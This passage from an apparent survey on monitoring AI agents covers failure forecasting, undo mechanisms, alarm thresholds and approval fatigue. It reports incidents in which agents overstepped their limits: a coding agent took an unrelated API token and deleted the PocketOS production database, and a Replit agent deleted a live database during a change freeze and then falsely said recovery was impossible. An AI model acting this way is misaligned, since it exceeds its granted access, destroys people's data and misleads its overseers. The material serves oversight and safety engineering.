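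Wang and Sun did not compare ProbGuard with a language-model judge. They suggest using a language model after the alarm to reconsider the agent's plan, which would limit this slow and expensive step to the runs that the monitor has flagged.

### Evidence from other teams

The three monitors have not been compared on the same data. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe ProbGuard as the closest earlier work but did not run it on their traces. The teams also define failure differently, as a forbidden physical state, a combination of data and tools, or an unfinished task. Their recall figures therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

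*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) offers some independent support for the general approach, though it does not replicate any of the three results. Its monitor estimates the probability that an agent will break one of its rules within the next three steps. When the risk is above a threshold, the agent generates five possible outputs, and the monitor selects the one with the fewest predicted violations. This reduced violations across the models and environments in the experiment. The experiment excluded models so capable that they rarely broke the rules, because a forecast is hard to test when there are few violations to predict. For the same reason, it is hard to know how these monitors would perform on agents that seldom do anything wrong.

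## Checking irreversible actions before they run

Forecasting cannot help when an agent's trace looks harmless until a single command does the damage. An agent may read configuration files and retry a failed login, as agents do in hundreds of runs that end well, and then delete a production database. The first clear evidence of danger is the command itself, so the check has to sit between the agent and the system that runs its commands, and hold each dangerous command until a person or a program approves it.

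### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post from the same weekend, describes these steps:

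1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing.
2. It ran into login details that did not match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway.
3. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
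4. It sent Railway a single command, volumeDelete, with this token. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

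Railway confirms the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He reproduces the same command and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. He does not mention the nine seconds or the mismatched login details, and says only that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the sign-up process did not make the choice obvious.

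Crane's account is the only source for what the agent did before the call. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model's explanation of an earlier action may be plausible without being the true cause.

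Crane said in a 27 April update, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, which matches the situation over the weekend but not these later statements. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say which copy Railway used.

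The database loss was therefore reversible, though nobody at PocketOS knew this for about three days. Recovering the data could not undo Saturday's disruption.

### A false report of permanent loss at Replit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. Although he had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reports. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data.

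The answer contradicted Replit's own documentation, which according to The Stack (2025) already described a rollback that included database changes. The Stack also doubts that a project Lemkin had built in a few days counted as "production". In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had hallucinated and that the company now makes it search the documentation first. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, accepts some of the blame because it had not realised the test and live versions of its app shared one database.

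Replit has since separated the two, which also changed how recovery works. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a production database requires a separate procedure, so the rollback that recovered Lemkin's data would not restore a production database today.

An agent's own statement about whether its action can be undone is therefore a poor signal for a monitor. If the agent wrongly says that recovery is impossible, people may abandon data they could have saved. Mistaken confidence in a backup is worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes such a case from October 2026, based on a Swedish newspaper's unnamed sources. An agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of a competition show, and the backup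 system had failed. The producers had to re-edit the whole season from the surviving raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor" and not AI.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The idea of planning for recovery before acting comes from database research. Long transactions can block other users of a database for hours, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) split them into short steps and gave each step a compensating transaction that counteracts it. They called the whole sequence a saga. If a trip-booking program reserves a flight and then a hotel but fails to reserve a car, the system cancels the two reservations in reverse order.

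Even then, another customer may have seen that the flight was full while the program held the last seat, and booked elsewhere. Actions therefore fall into three classes:

| Class | Best available recovery | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restores the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | Counteracts the effect but leaves a cost | Cancelling a flight for a fee |
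| Irreversible | None at an acceptable cost | Sending a customer list to a stranger |

*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the data, and the third because customers had turned up to find their bookings missing.

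Undoing an agent's action can also destroy changes made after it. The same paper tested three ways of restoring a text file after an agent had edited it and another person had then added to it. One put back the saved copy, which restored the original file exactly but erased the other person's work. Another merged the versions, which kept both the original text and the person's additions when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone else had since added to the table. A recovery test that only compares the restored state with the original would have counted both of these destructive restorations as successes.

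### One command, several classes

The command volumeDelete belongs to a different class depending on which copies of the data exist when it runs:

| Copies outside the volume | What the deletion costs | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A working backup taken just before | A short interruption | Reversible |
| A working backup from last night | Today's records, which staff re-enter from receipts | Compensable |
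| None | Everything | Irreversible |
| Only the provider's emergency copy | Depends on the provider | Unclear until someone asks |

Eleven days before the PocketOS incident (last row), another Railway customer deleted a volume with the same command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In another thread, *Database Recovery*, started by the user persone950, Railway's support bot answered that the company does not recover data lost through users' own actions. Even when a provider keeps an emergency copy, customers can recover deleted data only if the provider is willing to restore it.

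Whether one deletion can reach every copy matters more than the number of copies. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that manages $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, but the fund also had a backup with another company.

A check on a deletion should look up when the last backup ran, where it is, and whether anyone has tried restoring from it. A fixed label on the tool cannot contain this information. Many agents reach outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets the maker of a tool label it as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* rated 536 MCP tools on its own five-class scale. Its ratings disagreed with the labels for 118 of the 481 tools it could compare, or about a quarter.

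These ratings are drafts, and even people who know the scale apply it differently. One of the paper's two authors reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. The reviewed ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were stricter in 67 and were more lenient in 6. Some of the disagreement was about scope, such as whether to count every notification that an action might send to outsiders.

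### Learning which actions can be undone

Robotics researchers have tried to learn reversibility from experience instead of writing it down. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy returns the robot to its starting position so that it can try again. Before the forward policy acts, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. The action *a* in state *s* goes ahead only if

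*Q*reset(*s*, *a*) > *Q*min.

If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, *Q*reset is the probability that the reset will succeed. With *Q*min set to 0.4, the program blocks any action that would leave less than a 40% chance of a successful reset, and the reset policy takes over. ReGuard, the guardrail that learns to recover, has the same structure.

The team measured how often a person would have had to reset the robot by hand. In a small grid with squares that trap the agent, raising *Q*min from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. In a simulated pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. With a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and earned more reward.

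The estimate can be too high in states the robot has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several networks. In their most cautious setting, the program blocks an action if any network gives it a low value. The method also learns partly by getting stuck. A person can pick up a fallen robot, but every such mistake on a production database would be irreversible, so the training would have to use a disposable copy.

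Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) used the order in which states occur as a signal of irreversibility, which requires no reset policy. A glass is whole before it is broken, never after, whereas a door is open before it is closed about as often as after. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a network is trained on pairs of states from the same stretch of a run to learn whether the change from one to the other is more likely than the reverse. This training requires no labeled failures. If the network can predict which state came first, the change is probably irreversible.

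*Learning to Undo* (2025) lists weaknesses of this approach. The network compares only states that are close together in time, so it can classify a change that takes many steps to reverse as permanent. The approach also uses a single threshold for every situation. The paper replaces the network with a running estimate of reversibility, based on the agent's own experience over an adjustable number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback. In software, a deletion with a good backup also looks as permanent as one without if nobody restored a backup during the recorded runs.

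### Undo for language-model agents

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, work from written rules instead. For every tool that changes something, an expert records which other tool reverses or compensates for it, how certain this is, and how much the compensation loses. Before the agent calls a tool, POLAR searches these rules for a way back and checks some of the conditions against the current data. Each step of the way back gets a score between 0 and 1:

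- exact reversal: certainty
- compensation: certainty × (1 − loss)
- no way back: 0

The weakest step determines the total, and POLAR refuses the call if it is below 0.80. Suppose the expert is 95% certain that a cancellation works and sets the loss from its fee at 0.2. The score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so POLAR refuses the booking. If a smaller fee reduced the loss to 0.1, the score would be 0.86 and the booking would go ahead.

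Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service tasks in three industries with six language models, making 150 attempts for each combination of model and industry. The gate raised the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks, the score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two stronger ones. In the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, one of them by 0.24. The gate refuses actions that nothing can reverse, without considering whether the user wants them. Shoppers often ask for such actions, which may explain the lower retail scores.

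The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. The gains may also come from blocking calls in general, because weaker models make more wrong calls and any strict gate would stop some of them. Comparing POLAR with a gate that blocks the same number of calls at random would help separate the effect of choosing which calls to block from the effect of blocking in general.

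*Can You Undo It?* comes closer to measuring prevented harm. It replays 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. It identifies the action responsible in 29 runs where the attack succeeded. A simple rule that requires approval before every change would have caught 18 of these actions. The paper's own rule caught all 29 because, once the agent has read something, it also requires approval for any call that could send data to an unapproved destination. Catching the other 11 depended on treating web page retrieval as a possible leak.

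In 1,209 harmless runs, the paper's rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or before about one call in five. The simple rule would have required it almost as often, 1,895 times. Saving a copy of a file before the agent added to it made approval unnecessary in 15 cases, but only one of these was in a harmless run. A replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

Other projects make actions reversible by recording the agent's surroundings. StateFork, a tool from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026), saves the state of a computing session so that an agent can try one repair, restore the saved state and try another. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent request a return to an earlier state when its approach has stopped working, and keep a note on what went wrong to avoid repeating the mistake. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves versions of an agent's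 long-term memory but doesn't undo changes in outside services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms that undo outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

### Checks in use

**Confirmation.** The simplest check shows the proposed action to a person and waits for approval. The consultant CJ Combs told IT Brew that he added one to an agent that schedules sales meetings, because the agent might invite the wrong person. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, since an agent that can run a command can also type "DELETE" when the system asks for it. The person also needs to know what could be lost. The design in *Task-State Governance* previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks those it would not. Frequent requests can lead people to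 approve without reading.

**Delayed deletion.** A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through its API would take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already did. The software marks the volume for deletion and emails the owner a link to cancel. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so he would have had almost the whole period to cancel the deletion. The delay protects less well against a deletion that nobody notices. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on Friday afternoon, the period ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work.

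Another gap is that the delay covers the volume but not its contents, so an agent that can log in to the database can still empty every table at once. The delay can also cause confusion. In a support thread by meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user saw deleted volumes still in the list, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent that checks its own work could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command.

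**Snapshots and undo files.** The data company Rubrik sells a "rewind" function that takes snapshots of files, databases and settings and can reverse an agent's changes to them. Its manager Devvret Rishi warned IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside the customer's own systems are harder to undo. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to a fixed script that first writes an undo file containing the original state or the exact reverse operation. Unlike a delay, a snapshot also protects against overwriting, but it can only restore data to its state when the snapshot was taken.

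**Limited credentials.** If an agent's token cannot delete a production volume, there is no need to predict whether the agent will try. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. The PocketOS command would have failed with a token for the staging environment alone. But these scopes limit only where a token works. A project token created to manage web addresses might still be able to delete that project's volumes, so Crane also asks for limits on the type of operation. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and offers only a fixed set of operations.

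### Choosing which actions to check

Holding every command would make an agent too slow to be useful. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit organisation whose members include large technology companies, gives three criteria for how much checking an agent needs:

| Criterion | Calls for more checking | Calls for less |
|---|---|---|
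| Stakes | Handles financial data, can alter critical systems | Writes summaries, schedules meetings |
| Reversibility | Moves money, deletes data, sends messages | Works in a test environment |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Chooses and combines tools freely, remembers earlier sessions | Follows a fixed workflow |

The criteria work best together. An invitation sent to the wrong colleague can't be unsent, but the stakes are too low to require approval for every invitation. The PocketOS agent would have ranked high on all three criteria, because it could reach a critical system, delete data and pick up a token that nobody had given it for the task. Crane thought the agent was working in a test environment, which is listed as reversible in the table, so the rating has to reflect what the agent's credentials can reach, regardless of its assigned workspace.

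The report recommends checks before an action, during it and, through monitors of whole trajectories, across several steps, because no single check catches every failure. The table lists deletion as irreversible whether or not backups exist. A company with a 48-hour deletion delay and a tested off-site copy could let its agents delete volumes freely and require approval only for payments and outgoing messages, which neither safeguard can undo.

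## Setting the alarm threshold and getting the alarm acted on

The best alarm threshold depends on how rare failures are and how much harm false alarms and missed failures each cause. Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if the people who receive the alarms have stopped reading them.

### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

SafetyDrift had a recall of 94.7% and a false alarm rate of 11.8% in a test where about half the runs ended in a violation. Suppose a company uses a monitor with the same error rates on 1,000 runs, 10 of which would end in a violation. On average, the monitor would raise about 9.5 true alarms (10 × 0.947) and 117 false ones (990 × 0.118), so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, would be about 7.5%.

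In general, if a share *b* of runs fail, the recall is *r* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

| Violations per 1,000 runs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 (about the share in the test) | 502 | 55 | 90% |
| 100 | 95 | 106 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 117 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 118 | 0.8% |

To reach a precision of 50% with 10 violations per 1,000 runs, the monitor would need a false alarm rate below 1%.

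The false-alarm rate also has to be measured over whole runs. If a monitor checks each step separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps at random, it will raise a false alarm in 33% of harmless 40-step runs.

An alarm with 7.5% precision is still informative, because it raises the chance of a violation from 1% to 7.5%. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.06%. Whether 7.5% is high enough to justify stopping the agent depends on how much would be lost by stopping it.

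### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Let *p* be the probability that a run will fail if nobody intervenes, *c* the cost of intervening, and *A* the loss that an intervention averts when a failure really is coming. Intervening costs *c* every time and averts a loss of *pA* on average. It is therefore worthwhile when *pA* > *c*, or

*p* > *c* / *A*.

Suppose halting an agent and inspecting its work costs $50. Losing the database would cost $10,000, and halting the agent saves it in 80% of cases, so *A* is $8,000. The threshold is 50/8,000, or about 0.6%. Alarms with 7.5% precision are worth acting on, because each inspection costs $50 and averts an average loss of $600. If halting the agent also stopped a production line, raising the cost to $1,000, the threshold would be 12.5%, and operators would do better to ignore the same alarms.

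Lead time affects the threshold through *A*. If the alarm comes so late that halting saves the database in only 10% of cases, *A* falls to $1,000 and the threshold for a $50 inspection rises to 5%. After the point of no return, *A* is zero and the intervention is not worth its cost, however likely failure is.

The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. A monitor trained on data in which 53% of runs fail will give scores that are far too high for a system that fails once in 100 runs. To correct a score, engineers can convert it to odds (the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure), then multiply by the real odds of failure and divide by the odds in the training data. For example, a score of 90% means odds of 9. The real odds are 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, and the training odds were 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0101/1.13, or 0.08, which is a probability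 of about 7.5%. The correction assumes that failing runs and safe runs each look the same in service as they did in training.

### When the loss is unbounded or unknown

As *A* grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If the loss is infinite, any probability of failure above zero justifies intervening, and no monitor can rule out failure completely. The rule is then to intervene at every score, so the monitor no longer affects the decision.

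*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found nearly this result with a finite loss. In a test on 125 actions by coding agents, fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the rest. Sending a safe action to a person counted as a loss of 1, allowing an action that needed approval as a loss of 5, and allowing one that should have been blocked as a loss of 50. Sending almost everything to a person gave the lowest loss. At a ratio of 50 to 1, a 2% chance that an action should be blocked is enough to justify a review. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and the paper labels 83 of the 125 actions as risky, so a guard for routine work could probably let more actions through.

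When nobody can estimate the loss, an operator can use the formula in reverse to find the loss that a threshold implies. If an inspection costs $50 and the operator ignores every alarm with a failure probability below 1%, the operator is treating the avertable loss as at most $5,000. Managers may find it easier to judge whether that figure is far too low than to estimate the loss themselves.

Another option, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach, is to fix one error rate in advance and minimize the other. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an algorithm by Tong and colleagues that does this by ranking scores from one class of examples, such as safe runs. Someone still has to choose the rate, but staffing can guide that choice when no estimate of the loss exists.

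### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a known limit on the expected false alarm rate. It needs no examples of failure and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. For a target rate α, it works as follows:

1. Engineers collect *n* safe runs that the monitor has not trained on.
2. They record the highest score the monitor gives at any point in each run.
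3. They sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest.
4. They calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use the *k*th score as the threshold.
5. In service, the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 safe runs and a target of 10%, *k* is 90. If a new safe run comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. Stricter targets need more safe runs, with a minimum of 19 for a 5% target and 999 for a 0.1% target.

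The limit holds on average across possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, the true rate for any one set is typically between about 7% and 13%. Huang and colleagues calibrated PrefixGuard this way and likewise note that its 10% target limits only the expected rate. The limit also doesn't guarantee any level of recall, since a monitor that produced random numbers would meet it too.

The ranking argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new version of an agent can break this condition. If its safe runs are twice as long, the score has twice as many chances to cross the threshold. Assuming the steps are independent, a 10% false alarm rate then becomes 19%. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies the method to a two-armed robot, lists other ways the condition can fail, including worn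 hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior.

New tasks are a particular problem because engineers cannot collect calibration runs for them in advance. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that its scores for successful robot runs were similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which would help the threshold carry over. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues had less reassuring results in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) with VLA-TuG, a monitor that reads the internal state of a robot's control model. They chose its threshold with a stricter method that certifies, with a stated probability, limits on both false alarms and missed warnings. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified run of the experiment. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs,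 compared with at most 21% for the older methods. Engineers therefore need to measure the false alarm rate again after a change of task.

### A conformal warning for test pilots

For irreversible failures, limiting missed warnings may matter more than limiting false alarms. Engineers can use the same ranking argument to limit missed warnings if they calibrate on runs that failed. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* for a simulated aircraft whose exact handling the pilot does not know. The pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the warning must come at least 0.25 seconds before that.

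The monitor takes the last three readings, predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, and compares that prediction with examples from earlier simulations. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. Feldman and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 50 unsafe flights. They repeated the procedure with 10 sets of data and tested it on 500 flights. At each limit they tried, the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the limit.

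A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, caused fewer false alarms than the researchers' own score. They could use it only because they knew the exact definition of failure, and they designed their own score for cases where no simple formula exists. The test flights also came from the same simulator as the calibration flights, so they did not show how well the method works on a real aircraft that behaves differently from its model. A quarter-second warning leaves a pilot almost no time to abort the manoeuvre, because a person takes roughly that long to begin reacting to a simple signal.

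The main obstacle to this kind of calibration is the number of failures it needs. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, put the minimum at about 1/ε examples of failure for a miss rate of ε. Limiting misses to 1% therefore takes about 100 failures, which must come from a simulator if real failures are irreversible.

When failures are rare, an operator can accept a higher miss rate, meaning the share of failures that the monitor doesn't flag. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the share of all runs that fail without warning is at most the miss rate multiplied by the share of runs that fail. If 1% of runs fail and an operator accepts one failure without warning in 2,000 runs, a miss rate of 5% is low enough.

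### What a prediction is worth: the case of checkpointing

Supercomputers offer a clear way to measure the value of warnings. Long calculations regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of their state from which they can resume after a failure. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost when a failure strikes. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2018) works out how a failure predictor changes the best interval between checkpoints.

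Let *M* be the mean time between failures, *C* the time needed to save a checkpoint, *T* the interval between checkpoints and *r* the predictor's recall. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A failure without warning destroys half an interval of work on average, and such failures occur once every *M*/(1 − *r*). The share of time lost to these two causes is

*C*/*T* + (1 − *r*)*T*/(2*M*),

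which is smallest when

*T* = √(2*MC* / (1 − *r*)).

If failures come every 24 hours on average and a checkpoint takes 10 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 170 minutes without a predictor and 438 minutes with one that has 85% recall. The next table applies the formula to a predictor with that recall and 82% precision. It leaves out restart time after a failure, which is the same with or without a predictor.

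| Share of time lost | No predictor | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Saving regular checkpoints | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Redoing work after failures without warning | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Saving extra checkpoints after predictions | – | 0.7% |
| Total | 11.8% | 5.3% |

The formula assumes that the interval is short compared with the time between failures. *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2019) therefore caps the interval so that two failures or predictions seldom fall within it. In this example the cap is about 328 minutes, which raises the total loss only to 5.5%.

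The system should not act on every prediction. If the last checkpoint was *t* minutes ago, a failure would destroy *t* minutes of work. An extra checkpoint that takes *C* minutes saves time on average when *pt* > *C*, where *p* is the predictor's precision. This is the cost-based threshold again. If a checkpoint takes 10 minutes, predictions with 82% precision are worth acting on once the last checkpoint is more than 12 minutes old, and predictions with only 7.5% precision are worth acting on after 133 minutes.

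### Why recall usually matters more than precision

Aupy and colleagues conclude that designers of predictors should improve recall before precision. In one example, a missed failure destroys 219 minutes of work on average, while a false alarm wastes 10 minutes. In simulations, varying precision from 30% to 99% had little effect on wasted time, but varying recall over the same range had a large effect in all but one configuration. Even a weak predictor, with 40% precision and 70% recall, shortened a simulated job on 65,536 processors from 65.2 to 61.7 days.

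The exception was a very large machine with frequent failures and a low-precision predictor, which raised so many false alarms that better recall hardly helped. In another simulation, where extra checkpoints took twice as long as regular ones, the weak predictor brought no benefit on the largest machine. Precision therefore matters more than recall when false alarms are frequent and each one wastes a lot of time.

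Recall should count only warnings that come early enough to act on. A predictor by Gainaru and colleagues, listed in the 2018 paper, had 92% precision and warned of 40% of failures at least 10 seconds ahead, but only 3% at least 10 minutes ahead. If a checkpoint takes 10 minutes, the predictor's useful recall is 3%, and the best interval between checkpoints grows from 170 minutes to 172.

This analysis counts every false alarm as 10 minutes lost, whether it is the first or the thousandth. That is reasonable when the alarm triggers software that saves a file. When a person has to respond, each false alarm can make them less likely to pay attention to the next alarm, so precision matters more than it does in the formula.

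### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted operations at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, around 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997 as *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

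A valve at the outlet of one vessel had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Operators kept feeding liquid into the vessel until it overflowed into the pipes leading to the refinery's flare, and one of those pipes broke. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that rate. HSE found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritized, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. It recommended that operators learn to compare how much material enters and leaves a vessel, a check that does not depend on any single alarm.

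Two documents now guide the design of industrial alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide that a British association of equipment users first published in 1999, judges the average number of alarms per operator in normal running:

| Average rate | Assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |

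Under ISA-18.2, a 2009 International Society of Automation standard, an alarm flood begins when one operator receives ten or more alarms in ten minutes. Each operator at Milford Haven received about 13 times that number, if they shared the alarms equally. The standard also reserves the word "alarm" for signals that require a timely response, so a message that calls for no action should go to a log.

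These figures come from industrial control rooms and are only a starting point for people who supervise software, but they show how easily a monitor can produce more alarms than people can handle. A company with 10,000 agent runs a day, 1% of which would end in a violation, would get about 1,260 alarms a day from the monitor in the first example. If each person handles one alarm every ten minutes, the company would need almost nine people on duty around the clock. For one person on duty to keep up, it would have to cut the false alarm rate from 11.8% to about 0.5% without losing recall. Filters that wait for repeated high scores can help, but they delay warnings.

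### Messages that nobody treated as alarms at Knight Capital

The useful alarms at Milford Haven were lost among hundreds of others. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, also had useful messages, but they were never meant to be alarms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the case in its October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused function called Power Peg, and the new orders switched it on. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

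In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million. During the incident, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

The first email gave 89 minutes' notice, more than enough time to keep one server out of service. This would count as a success for the monitor if it were judged by lead time and recall. But nobody had a duty to read the message or an instruction to stop the server if it arrived before trading. Staff might still have misunderstood the email, since it did not say that the eighth server had the wrong software.

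### Approving an agent's requests by habit

Many AI agents ask a person to approve risky actions, and each request works like an alarm with very low precision. People who see many requests start to approve them without looking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both name this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

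The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and partway through replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

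Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks commands in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the classifier had allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to promote the classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and they might guard their own company's database more carefully. Data from ordinary use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most of these approvals may be correct because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because plans are rarer and easier to judge, or because the users want something different.

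Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same effect in real software projects. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of the reviews to the latest tenth.

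The agents' code may have improved over those seven months, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues could not measure code quality, but they found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which is some evidence that better code was not the whole explanation. Reviewers still withheld approval in most cases, so their scrutiny may have declined, but they were not approving code automatically.

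Habit can also lead people to turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent, however. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic usage data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

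### Rationing requests for attention

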